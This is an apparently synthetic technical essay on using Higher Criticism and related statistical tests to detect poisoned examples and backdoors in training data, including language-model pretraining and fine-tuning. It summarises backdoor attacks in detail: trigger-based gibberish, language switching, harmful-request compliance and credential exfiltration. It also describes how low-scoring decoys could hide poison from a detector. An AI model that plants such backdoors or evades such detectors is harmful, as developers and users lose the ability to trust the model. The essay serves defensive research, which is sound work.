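# Higher Criticism and poisoned training data: detecting a few corrupted examples when the attacker chooses them

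## Poisoned training examples and the question a global test answers

Higher Criticism is a statistical test for a few slightly unusual values among a great many ordinary ones. Data poisoning is an attack on machine learning in which someone adds or alters training examples to make the model misbehave. Recent experiments suggest that an attacker may need only a few hundred corrupted documents among many millions. Higher Criticism has a mathematical guarantee when unusual values are roughly that rare. In its standard model, with enough data, it detects their presence whenever any test could. The guarantee depends on assumptions about how the unusual values arose, which an attacker has every reason to violate. No published study seems to apply Higher Criticism to a poisoned training set, so anyone judging its usefulness there has to rely on theorems, experiments on other tests, and calculation.

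### Poisoning and backdoors

Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) observe in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that conventional computer security keeps outsiders out, whereas people who build datasets often invite them in. Much training data comes from anonymous, unverified sources on the web. Some attackers exploit this to make a model worse overall or to change its answer on one particular input. Others plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. The model works normally without the trigger, so ordinary tests of its quality don't reveal the backdoor.

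The best-known image example uses road signs. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained a classifier that recognised American street signs correctly but mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when it had a yellow Post-it note on it. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than 1%. The attacker in that study controlled the whole training process. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed a weaker attacker who knew nothing about the model, couldn't see the training data, and could only add a few pictures to it. With about 50 pictures added to some 600,000, a face recognition system mistook people with a certain accessory, such as reading glasses, for the attacker's chosen person more than 90% of the time.

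Poisoning text is just as simple. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) made each poisoned document by taking the opening of an ordinary one, then adding a short trigger string and several hundred randomly chosen tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). A model trained on enough of these documents writes gibberish whenever the trigger appears in its prompt, and normal prose otherwise.

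These attackers all insert new examples, but an attacker can also alter existing ones, for instance by switching labels or by changing an image so slightly that its label still looks right. For a second backdoor, Souly and colleagues put a trigger at a random point in existing documents and replaced the next 300 tokens with a German translation, so that the model would learn to change language. Altering web data can cost little: according to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, for about $60. Attackers can also write on other people's pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated that a comment aimed at a random web page has a 0.13% chance of ending up in a training set, after allowing for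 pages without comments, text extraction and quality filters. At roughly that rate, getting 250 poisoned documents into a training set would take between 100,000 and a million attempts, which is within reach of automated commenting.

The distinction between inserting and altering examples matters for a statistical test in two ways. First, insertion increases the number of examples, while alteration keeps the number fixed and turns some clean examples into poisoned ones. This difference hardly affects the arithmetic when poison is very rare. Second, an attacker who alters an example has usually seen it first, whereas Chen's attacker didn't need to see the training data.

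### Ten scores

A statistical test needs a number for each training example, called a score, that is meant to be larger for poisoned examples. The score might measure how far an example lies from its neighbours inside the model, or how improbable its text is. Suppose that ten examples have the scores below, and that the scores of clean examples follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This distribution of clean scores is called the null distribution, and we use it to convert each score into a p-value, the probability that a clean example scores at least as high.

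| Score | −1.2 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-value | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.055 | 0.029 | 0.018 |

The highest score, 2.1, is unremarkable because ten clean examples with independent scores would include one at least that high about one time in six. A test based only on the highest score (the max test) would therefore not flag the set at any usual significance level.

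Counting the high scores gives a different impression. Suppose the analyst decided beforehand to count the scores above 1.5. A clean example exceeds that cutoff with probability 0.067, so ten clean examples should yield 0.67 such scores on average. The table has three. Ten clean examples produce three or more only 2.5% of the time, which is therefore the false alarm rate of a rule that raises the alarm at three or more.

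Power is the probability that the rule raises an alarm when some examples are poisoned. If three of the ten examples are poisoned, and poisoning raises a score by 2, the rule has a power of about 52%. Lowering the threshold to two high scores would raise the power to 85%, but it would also raise the false alarm rate to 14%. Any comparison between tests has to hold either the power or the false alarm rate fixed.

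The cutoff of 1.5 was arbitrary. Higher Criticism tries many cutoffs and finds the one where the number of small p-values most exceeds what chance predicts, measured in standard deviations. The analyst then has to correct for trying many cutoffs, since the best one will usually show some excess even on clean data.

### Detecting, finding and removing

Counting rules, the max test and Higher Criticism are all global tests. Each one tests whether any example in the set is poisoned, without identifying which ones are.

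Finding the poisoned examples is harder than detecting that some are present. If three of the ten examples are poisoned, each of those three has a 31% chance of scoring below 1.5, while the seven clean ones produce, on average, a total of about half a score above 1.5. Somebody who deleted everything above 1.5 would often leave poison in and throw good data out. In many situations, an analyst can be fairly sure that a set contains poison but unable to tell which examples are poisoned.

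Removing the backdoor is a separate task. Deleting the corrupted examples does not change a model that has already learned from them, so the developer has to retrain or repair it. Goldblum and colleagues group defences similarly, into methods that identify corrupted examples, methods that flag corrupted models after training, and methods that train robustly or correct a model afterwards.

Higher Criticism tests only whether a dataset contains poisoned examples, without identifying which ones. A developer would like to know more, but a warning is still useful. The developer can respond by holding back a batch of data, investigating its source, or paying for a slower and more expensive search.

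### How few documents are enough

The smaller the share of poisoned examples an attack needs, the harder it is for a global test to detect. Earlier work on pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns from general text, usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions instead fixed the number of poisoned documents.

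They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for making good use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each dataset and used three random seeds for every combination, which made 72 models. They measured the attack's success by how much the trigger in the prompt raised perplexity, which is how unpredictable the model's output is. A rise of 50 meant the text was visibly degraded.

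The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model on its standard dataset and 0.00016% for the largest. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text made no visible difference. The backdoors also took hold at similar points in training, after the models had processed similar numbers of poisoned documents.

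Experiments that needed less compute gave similar results. Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the share of poisoned examples between 0.1% and 5%. The success of the language-switching backdoor depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share. In fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a raw model into an assistant, they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect, and GPT-3.5-turbo behaved similarly. The number of poisoned examples needed was nearly constant, but it rose when many of them shared a training batch, perhaps because the model then took fewer separate learning steps on poisoned data.

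### Why poison gets rarer as datasets grow

If the number of poisoned examples, *s*, stays fixed while the total number, *n*, grows, the fraction *s*/*n* shrinks towards zero. When the training text is divided into pieces of 1,680 tokens, the smallest model's standard dataset has about 7 million pieces and the largest model's has about 155 million. With 250 poisoned pieces in each dataset, the poisoned fraction is one in 29,000 for the smallest model and one in 620,000 for the largest.

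The defender's position is worse than the fractions alone suggest, because the noise also grows with the dataset. The sum of *n* independent standard normal scores varies by about √*n*, which is 2,700 for the small dataset and 12,400 for the large one. Each of the 250 poisoned pieces would need its score to rise by about 11 in the small dataset, or 50 in the large one, to move the sum by even one standard deviation. A test based on the average score is therefore hopeless at this scale, and any useful test has to focus on the highest scores, where clean examples are scarce.

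Statisticians measure this rarity with a sparsity exponent β, defined by *s* = *n*^(1−β). In this example β rises from 0.65 to 0.71, and it would approach 1 if *n* grew without limit.

### Replications and exceptions from 2026

Later work also supports a fixed count in fine-tuning, though the count differs by attack. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, planted a backdoor that makes an AI agent send out the user's credentials once the system date reaches a chosen year. In 161 training runs, they varied the number of clean and poisoned examples separately. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with success rates between 23% and 99.7%. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*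 (2026) describes an attack that extracts private training data, in which 100 poisoned examples had a similar effect as the dataset grew from 2,500 to 10,000. Both studies varied the clean data only about fourfold, so they are weaker evidence on dilution than Souly's fine-tuning experiments, which varied it a hundredfold.

It is less certain that such backdoors last. Souly's pretraining backdoors did not survive the later training that makes a model safe and helpful. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, had more success with documents that state the malicious rule in plain prose. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, put them through clean post-training, and checked whether a trigger made the resulting agent run an attacker's command. With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the tokens, the attack succeeded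 at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts with the trigger and on none without it. The 1.4% figure comes from a single run. With poison at 0.1% of the tokens, the same attack reached 20%, so the amount of poison still matters a good deal for a backdoor that has to survive further training.

The effect of some kinds of poison depends on the percentage of examples poisoned rather than the number. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used innocuous-looking answers to pass on a hidden fondness for a chosen subject, and found that 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 were as potent as 4,000 among 10,000. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that general damage, meaning a model's loss of quality on clean text, grows roughly as a power of the poisoned fraction. An attacker using these kinds of poison has to corrupt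 more examples as the dataset grows, so the poison does not become rarer, as a fixed number of examples would. Higher Criticism matters most for backdoors that a few hundred documents can plant.

Clean data can make poison stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by another model that had been instructed to answer in German. Every prompt contained the name Michael. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When they mixed in 100,000 similar lists produced without the name or the instruction, the resulting model answered prompts containing the name in German 72% of the time. This is probably because a model needs the clean lists to learn that the name distinguishes the poisoned ones. The effect required at least about 500 poisoned lists, and it weakened when training batches contained fewer than one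 poisoned list on average. A defence that scores each example by itself, or a suspicious batch separately from the rest of the data, could miss such poison altogether.

### What the guarantee requires

Even a score that does respond to poison is only raw material for the test. Applied to training data, the guarantee behind Higher Criticism requires five things:

1. The analyst knows the distribution that clean scores follow.
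2. The scores of clean examples are independent of one another.
3. The corruptions are independent of one another too.
4. The attacker places the poison without having seen the clean data.
5. Poisoning raises the score of each corrupted example by at least a certain amount.

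## How Higher Criticism works and where detection becomes possible

Suppose for now that the training data meet all five requirements. The idea for Higher Criticism comes from a story that the statistician John Tukey told his Princeton students in 1976, retold in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004). A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level. A senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average.

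Tukey turned the colleague's objection into a statistic: the fraction of tests that are significant minus the fraction expected by chance, divided by the standard deviation of that fraction. The psychologist has 4.4% where chance predicts 5%, and the standard deviation is 1.4 percentage points, which gives about −0.4. Tukey suggested treating 2 or more as a sign that some of the effects tested are real. The psychologist would have needed 20 significant results to reach that threshold. Tukey called this second level of testing "higher criticism", a term already used for a school of biblical scholarship.

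### The statistic

Tukey's version looks only at the 5% level. A few strongly shifted scores might show up better at the 0.1% level, and many weakly shifted ones at 10%, and the analyst doesn't know beforehand which to expect. Donoho and Jin therefore compute the same quantity at every level up to a limit, usually one half, and keep the largest value. The procedure has three steps:

1. Convert the *n* scores to p-values and sort them from smallest to largest, writing p(i) for the one in position i.
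2. For each i up to *n*/2, compute √*n* × (i/*n* − p(i)) / √(p(i) × (1 − p(i))).
3. Take the maximum. This is the Higher Criticism statistic, HC.

The formula works because exactly i of the *n* p-values are no larger than p(i), so the observed fraction at or below p(i) is i/*n*, while the fraction expected by chance is p(i). Sorting takes most of the computing time, so the test runs quickly even for hundreds of millions of scores.

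For the ten scores in the previous section, the first five positions give 2.0, 3.2, 3.4, 1.5 and 1.3. HC is the largest of these, 3.4, which comes from the third-highest score, 1.6. Ten clean examples would reach an HC of 3.4 about 10% of the time. The rule that fixed its cutoff at 1.5 in advance gave a false alarm only 2.5% of the time, so for these data, searching for the best cutoff makes the false alarm probability about four times higher.

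### Critical values

To use HC as a test, the analyst needs a critical value that the HC score rarely exceeds on clean data. Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, simulated 100,000 clean datasets at each of four sizes between 1,000 and 125,000 scores to find these values. At the 5% level, the critical value was about 4.75 at every size. It was about 10 at the 1% level and over 30 at the 0.1% level.

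These values climb so steeply because of the smallest p-value. Among *n* clean examples it is usually near 1/*n*, but by luck it can be far smaller, and then the formula divides by a number close to zero. The term for the smallest p-value exceeds a large value *t* with probability roughly 1/*t*². At *t* = 10 that is 1%, which accounts for nearly all the false alarms at that level.

Donoho and Jin's remedy is a variant called HC+, which skips every position where p(i) is below 1/*n*. Its critical values are much lower, at between 3.17 and 3.30 for the 5% level, just under 4 for 1%, and about 5 for 0.1%. The skipped p-values still count towards i at later positions, so HC+ will detect a cluster of extreme scores, but one or two add too little to trigger it. HC+ also needs a large dataset. With only ten scores, it would skip the three most informative positions and return 1.5.

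The simulations stop at 125,000 scores, but theory suggests that larger datasets need only slightly higher critical values. On clean data, HC grows like √(2 log log *n*), which is 2.3 for a million scores and 2.5 for ten billion. (All logarithms here are natural.) Extrapolating from the simulations gives a 5% critical value for HC+ of about 3.4 at a few hundred million scores.

### A million scores, a thousand of them poisoned

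Donoho and Jin's review includes a simulation with a million scores, of which about a thousand have a shift of 2. Over 100 repetitions, the HC values with and without the shifted scores were well separated. To show where the evidence comes from, the table below compares the number of extra scores the poison adds above each cutoff with the random variation in the number of clean scores above it.

| Cutoff | Expected above it if all are clean | Extra due to poison | Standard deviation | Excess in standard units |
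|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 158,655 | 683 | 365 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 22,750 | 477 | 149 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 1,350 | 157 | 37 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 32 | 23 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Half of the poisoned examples score above 2, but so many clean ones do too that the poison barely stands out. Only 8% of the poisoned examples score above 3.4, yet the excess is largest at that cutoff, about 4.4. At higher cutoffs, too few poisoned examples remain. An average excess of 4.4 is enough for HC+ to detect the poisoning at least 80% of the time at the 5% significance level.

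Even so, more than half of the 55 or so examples that score above 4 are clean.

### The detection boundary

Donoho and Jin study when detection is possible in general using the rare-weak model, in which poisoned examples make up a smaller fraction of the dataset and their scores shift further as the dataset grows. A dataset of *n* examples contains *s* = *n*^(1−β) poisoned ones, and each of their scores rises by μ = √(2r log *n*). The highest of *n* clean scores is roughly √(2 log *n*), so at r = 1 a typical poisoned example scores as high as the most extreme clean one. The interesting cases have r below 1.

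The calculation in the table now carries over to any *n*. Place the cutoff at √(2q log *n*), where q is the analyst's choice, and ignore factors that grow more slowly than any power of *n*:

- About *n*^(1−q) clean examples score above the cutoff, and this number varies randomly by about *n*^((1−q)/2).
- A poisoned example scores above a cutoff higher than μ with probability about *n*^(−(√q−√r)²), so the poison adds about *n*^(1−β−(√q−√r)²) examples.
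- The excess in standard units is the second quantity divided by the random variation in the first, which is *n* to the power (1+q)/2 − β − (√q−√r)².

If some q makes that exponent positive, the excess grows without limit and eventually far exceeds the critical value, which barely grows. The exponent is largest at q = 4r, which puts the best cutoff at 2μ, twice the typical poisoned score. Donoho and Jin call this a surprise, since poisoned scores are most common around μ. The higher cutoff works better because clean scores become rare faster than poisoned ones do. At q = 4r the exponent equals r − (β − 1/2), so detection works when r exceeds β − 1/2.

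This holds while r is at most 1/4. For a stronger shift, 2μ would lie above almost every clean score, and there is nothing to gain from looking that far out. The best choice is then q = 1, and the exponent becomes (1−β) − (1−√r)². Together the two cases give the detection boundary:

- r = β − 1/2 for β between 1/2 and 3/4
- r = (1 − √(1−β))² for β between 3/4 and 1

HC succeeds everywhere above this boundary as *n* grows, and the analyst doesn't have to know β or r to use it.

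The boundary is easier to read as a shift μ. On the first branch, μ = √(log(*n*/*s*²)). On the second, μ = √(2 log *n*) − √(2 log *s*), the shift at which the highest of the *s* poisoned scores matches the highest of the *n* clean ones.

### Why no test does better

If the analyst knew β and r, the best test would be the likelihood ratio test, which divides the probability of the observed scores under the poisoned model by their probability under the clean one. According to Donoho and Jin's review, Ingster proved that even this test fails below the boundary, and Jin later proved it independently.

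The first branch follows from the variance of the likelihood ratio. On clean data the ratio has mean 1 and variance about (*s*²/*n*) × (e^(μ²) − 1), as long as that quantity is small. When the variance is close to zero, the ratio is almost always close to 1, so it can't separate poisoned datasets from clean ones. This happens when μ² is well below log(*n*/*s*²), which is the first branch. For rarer poison the variance is misleading, because most of it comes from scores so high that *n* clean examples almost never produce one. Leaving those scores out gives the second branch.

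The theorem covers every test that uses only these *n* scores. A developer who finds a more sensitive score raises μ and may cross the boundary. The theorem also assumes that the poison is placed at random, and the boundary is higher for an attacker who sees the data first.

### Poison of uneven strength

Real poison wouldn't raise every score by the same amount. Cai and Wu (2018), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, allow the poisoned scores to follow almost any distribution. They compare the distribution of a single example's score in clean data with its distribution in partly poisoned data, using the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Detection is possible when the squared distance is much larger than 1/*n*, and impossible when it is much smaller.

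This leads to a formula for the critical β, the largest at which detection is possible. Let α(u) log *n* be the log-likelihood ratio of poisoned to clean examples at a score of u√(2 log *n*). The critical β is 1/2 plus the maximum over u of α(u) − u² + min(u², 1)/2, or just 1/2 if that maximum is negative. When every poisoned score shifts by the same amount, α(u) = 2u√r − r and the formula gives the boundary above. Cai and Wu also prove that HC detects the poison whenever β is below the critical value, under mild conditions on how α behaves as *n* grows.

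The strongest shifts therefore determine whether the poisoning can be detected. If a tenth of the poisoned examples have r = 0.25 and the rest have no shift, the detection boundary is the same as if all of them had r = 0.25, because dividing *s* by ten doesn't change β in the limit. In a dataset of realistic size, however, 25 shifted documents are much harder to detect than 250.

HC can also detect poisoned scores that have the same average as clean ones but are more spread out. If their variance σ² is at least 2, a two-sided version of HC detects them when β is below 1 − 1/σ². At β = 0.7, this requires a standard deviation of about 1.8.

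HC loses its optimality when some examples carry much more information than others. *Thresholding the Higher Criticism Test Statistic for Optimality in a Heterogeneous Setting* (Chan, 2023) studies comparisons between two tables of counts, where cells with larger counts can reveal smaller differences. In one example, each cell's count normally splits at random between the two tables, but in a few cells all of it lands in one table. When the average count is half of log *n*, Chan's formulas imply that ordinary HC can detect these cells up to β = 0.71, and the best possible test up to 0.75. HC also reaches 0.75 if it is computed only on cells with counts above a threshold, and several thresholds are tried. The same adjustment could matter for training data, because documents vary in length and a score averaged over tokens is more precise for long ones.

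### Simpler tests and close relatives

The max test has the boundary r = (1 − √(1−β))² for β from 1/2 to 1. This boundary is optimal when β is at least 3/4, so HC has no advantage in the limit when *s* is below *n*^(1/4). Below β = 3/4, HC works at smaller r than the max test. The difference is largest near β = 1/2, where the max test needs r above 0.086 and HC needs only a positive r.

When *s* exceeds √*n*, HC still beats the max test, and Kou and Walther (2019) note in *Large-Scale inference with block structure* that it remains optimal. But with that many poisoned examples, a plain average of the scores works too. HC therefore beats both simple tests only when *s* is between *n*^(1/4) and √*n*. For a million examples, that is 32 to 1,000 poisoned ones.

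Two other familiar methods do no better. Used as a global test, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the share of false discoveries in a list of findings, has the same boundary as the max test. Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of all the p-values, fails for every β above 1/2 unless the shift exceeds √(2 log *n*).

The Berk–Jones statistic is a closer rival. It also scans the sorted p-values, but at each position where p(i) is below i/*n* it computes

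i log(i/(*n* p(i))) + (*n* − i) log((1 − i/*n*)/(1 − p(i))),

which is the log-likelihood ratio between a true rate of i/*n* and a rate of p(i). Its detection boundary is the same as HC's. The two differ most at the extreme end of the data. In one clean dataset out of a thousand, the smallest p-value is below 0.001/*n*, and that single value pushes HC above 31. The corresponding Berk–Jones term is only 5.9, or about 3.4 when converted to standard units.

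Donoho and Jin show that HC grows faster than Berk–Jones in part of the detectable region as *n* increases, but Kou and Walther report that Berk–Jones appears to perform better on finite samples. The finite-sample comparison matters more for a real dataset, although HC+ removes much of HC's trouble with extreme values.

### Where poisoning attacks fall

The boundary describes what happens as *n* grows without limit, and real datasets can be far from that limit. Donoho and Jin illustrate this at β = 1/2, where in theory detection eventually succeeds for any positive r. With r = 0.05, the expected excess at the theoretically best cutoff is 1.6 standard units for a million scores and 2.3 for ten billion. Even the larger value is below the level that HC typically reaches on clean data.

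The next table compares direct calculations with the theory. The two image rows use a training set of 50,000 images, of which 50 or 500 are poisoned. The document rows use Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents with their smallest and largest standard datasets. Assuming 1,000 tokens per document, these datasets contain 12 million and 260 million documents. The last three columns give the shift at which each test has 80% power with a 5% false alarm rate.

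| Poisoned examples | β | Boundary as *n* grows | HC+ | Max test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 of 1 million scores | 0.50 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 500 of 50,000 images | 0.43 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 50 of 50,000 images | 0.64 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 11 |
| 250 of 12 million documents | 0.66 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 34 |
| 250 of 260 million documents | 0.72 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 160 |

The HC+ figures slightly overstate what the test requires, because they count only the evidence at the single best cutoff, while the real test searches all cutoffs. With 500 poisoned images, *s* is above √*n*, so β is below 1/2 and the boundary is a shift of √*n*/*s*, the formula for common poison.

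HC+ is clearly the best of the three tests only in the first row, where *s* equals √*n*. With 500 poisoned images, the average beats it. In the other three rows, *s* lies between *n*^(1/4) and *n*^(1/2), where HC should in theory beat the max test, but the max test does about as well. The theoretical gap between them is small. With 250 poisoned documents out of 260 million, their detection boundaries are shifts of 2.89 and 2.90. If the number of poisoned documents stays at 250, the gap disappears once the dataset exceeds 3.9 billion documents, because 250 is then less than *n*^(1/4).

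Both tests still work well under dilution, unlike the average. The shift that HC+ needs rises only from 3.2 on the smaller text dataset to 3.8 on the larger one.

A better test might improve on these figures, but only up to a bound set by the variance of the likelihood ratio, which holds at any *n*. With a 5% false alarm rate, no test can reach 50% power when the shift is below 1.6 for the 50 images, 2.2 for the smaller text dataset, or 2.8 for the larger one.

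Donoho and Jin's review reports that, for reasonably large datasets, the zone between near-certain failure and near-certain success is fairly narrow. The table is consistent with this, because a narrow zone can still lie well above the theoretical boundary. For the largest dataset, the power of the max test rises from 50% to 95% as the shift increases from 3.5 to 4.0, while the boundary is at 2.9.

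### What it takes to find the poison

Listing the poisoned examples takes a larger shift than detecting them, and how much larger depends on how accurate the list has to be. Gao and Stoev (2018), in *Fundamental Limits of Exact Support Recovery in High Dimensions*, compare two standards. A list is mostly right if the share of it that is clean and the share of poisoned examples missing from it both shrink towards zero. This requires r above β, or a shift of √(2 log(*n*/*s*)). An exactly right list requires r above (1 + √(1−β))², or a shift of √(2 log *n*) + √(2 log *s*), because the cutoff must lie above every clean score and below every poisoned one.

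*Five Shades of Grey* (Gao, 2019) adds standards in between. A developer who can't accept flagging even one clean example, but can accept missing a small share of the poison, needs r above 1 regardless of β. Gao's lower bounds apply only to methods that flag every example scoring above some cutoff. For exact recovery, Gao and Stoev show that no other kind of method does better when the clean scores are independent and normal. *Variable selection with Hamming loss* (2015) also gives sharp thresholds for exact and "almost full" recovery.

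At β = 3/4, the squared shifts needed for detection, a mostly right list and an exact list are in the ratio 1 : 3 : 9. Gao and Stoev explain this ratio in terms of repeated measurements. If each example had several independent scores, averaging them would reduce the noise, so a mostly right list would need three times as many scores per example as detection, and an exact list nine times as many.

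The table gives the corresponding shifts for the poisoning cases. For a mostly right list, the direct figure is the shift at which a list can contain 90% of the poisoned examples while only 10% of its entries are clean. For an exact list, it is the shift at which the list is perfect 90% of the time.

| Poisoned examples | Detection with HC+ | Mostly right list: theory | Mostly right list: direct | Exact list: theory | Exact list: direct |
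|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 of 50,000 images | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 8.2 | 8.5 |
| 50 of 50,000 images | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 7.4 | 7.8 |
| 250 of 12 million documents | 3.2 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 9.0 | 9.3 |
| 250 of 260 million documents | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.5 | 9.5 | 9.8 |

For the largest dataset, when the shift is between about 4 and 6, a developer can be confident that poison is present but can't reliably list the poisoned documents. At a shift of 4, for example, half of the poisoned documents score above 4, but so do about 8,200 clean ones, so more than 98% of the documents above that cutoff would be clean.

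However, a developer who wants to stop the attack may not need a reliable list of poisoned documents. Deleting every document that scores above 2.7 would remove about 90% of the poison, along with some 850,000 clean documents, or a third of a percent of the dataset. About 25 poisoned documents would remain, and Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 100. When clean data are this plentiful, a score good enough for detection may also be good enough for crude filtering.

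## Getting valid p-values when the clean distribution is unknown

The calculations so far have assumed that clean scores are standard normal, but this isn't guaranteed for real scores. Arias-Castro and Wang (2013) point out in *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* that the main optimality results for Higher Criticism all assume an exactly known null distribution. A developer has to get that distribution from either the suspect data or other data that seem to be clean.

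### What a score can be

One common score is the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts an example. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents contain several hundred random tokens, so they should have a high loss. Another is the distance between an example's internal representation (the numbers a network computes before its output) and those of typical examples. The usual version, the Mahalanobis distance, gives more weight to directions in which clean examples vary little.

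A score can also measure influence, or how strongly the model's behaviour on one example is tied to its behaviour on another. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses influence to detect inputs that trigger a backdoor. The method makes many small random changes to a trained model's weights and records the loss on the suspect input and on a few trusted examples after each change. If the model processes them all the same way, the losses rise and fall together. A weak correlation suggests that the model processes the suspect input by a different mechanism. Keenan and colleagues avoid distances between internal representations because attackers can craft inputs whose representations look normal.

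None of these scores has a null distribution known from theory. The squared Mahalanobis distance would follow a chi-squared distribution if representations were normal with a known mean and covariance, but those conditions don't hold. *LLmFPCA-detect* (Dubey, Guha and colleagues, 2025) computes a chi-squared probability of this kind to find unusual periods in people's writing, but uses it only as a score. It gets its p-values another way, because estimated parameters and non-normal errors can make the chi-squared distribution wrong. The distribution of losses is no easier to derive, since it depends on the model, its training, and the mix of languages, genres and lengths in the data.

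Researchers usually rate a score by its AUROC, the probability that a random poisoned example scores higher than a random clean one. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, an AUROC of 0.98 corresponds to a shift of 2.9 standard deviations. Otherwise, AUROC is a poor guide to how well HC can detect poisoning. *Beyond Validity* (2026) shows that detectors with the same AUROC can differ in power by tens of percentage points, because power depends on how many anomalies score above nearly all the clean examples.

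### How a 1% error causes a false alarm

Suppose clean scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1, but the analyst believes it is 0.99 and divides every score by 0.99. A score of 1.98 then becomes 2. About 2.39% of clean examples score above 1.98, but the analyst expects only 2.28% to be above 2 after rescaling. The table shows the effect of this error on poison-free datasets of three sizes. The figures are direct calculations, not published results.

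| Clean scores | Expected above 2 | Extra due to the 1% error | Standard deviation | HC term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 569 | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |
| 1 million | 22,750 | 1,100 | 149 | 7.4 |
| 260 million | 5.9 million | 286,000 | 2,400 | 119 |

The error is tolerable with 25,000 scores, but with a million it pushes HC far above the 5% critical value of HC+, about 3.4. In the previous section, a thousand poisoned examples among a million produced an average excess of only 4.4. A larger dataset needs a more accurate null distribution because the extra count grows in proportion to *n*, while random variation grows only as √*n*. An error in the other direction lowers the HC term by about as much and can hide poisoned examples.

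### Estimating the null from the suspect data

The statistician Bradley Efron popularised the empirical null, a null distribution that the analyst fits to the scores being tested. It works because most of the scores are clean.

Donoho and Jin apply this idea to two gene datasets. For each gene, they compare its average activity in patients with two kinds of cancer, using a statistic that should in theory follow Student's t-distribution. In practice such statistics often don't, perhaps because of hidden variation between genes. Donoho and Jin therefore subtract the mean of all the statistics, divide by their standard deviation, and treat the results as standard normal. HC is 6.1 for 3,571 genes in leukaemia and 13.3 for 12,533 genes in lung cancer. In simulations with normal scores, the probability of an HC of at least 6.1 is about 0.00005.

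This method assumes that clean scores are normal and that only their mean and spread are unknown. If the scores are normal, estimating these two values has little effect on HC. The random error in a standard deviation estimated from *n* normal scores is about 1/√(2*n*), or 0.07% for a million. This error changes the HC term by about half a unit at any *n*, because it shrinks as fast as HC's sensitivity grows.

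Poison adds another error by raising the overall standard deviation. A thousand poisoned examples with a shift of 2 among a million raise it by 0.2%, which reduces their largest average excess from 4.4 to 3.8. An attacker can raise it further with very low-scoring decoys, which HC doesn't flag because it is one-sided and counts only high scores. Adding 800 examples that score −5 raises the standard deviation by another 1% and reduces the excess to about 2.7, which is usually too low for an alarm. When the score is a loss, highly repetitive text might serve as a decoy, since a language model predicts it easily. A developer who plotted the lowest scores would notice these decoys.

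The standard defence is to estimate the centre by the median, and the spread by the median distance from it, divided by 0.674. A few corrupted examples can hardly move these estimates, however extreme their scores are. Corrupting *s* of the *n* examples raises the spread estimate by a fraction of at most about 1.2*s*/*n*, so the 800 decoys would change it by less than 0.1%.

*False discovery rate control with unknown null distribution* (Roquain and Verzelen, 2019) examines how much corruption this approach can withstand. It considers independent scores, most of which are normal with an unknown mean and spread, while the rest can be anything. The benchmark is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with the true null distribution. The same procedure with median-based estimates of the null does as well in the limit if the number of corrupted scores is well below *n*/log *n*, which is about 72,000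 for a million scores. If the number is well above that, no procedure can both limit false discoveries and match the benchmark's power. Roquain and Verzelen prove this by constructing two mixtures that look the same but have different null distributions.

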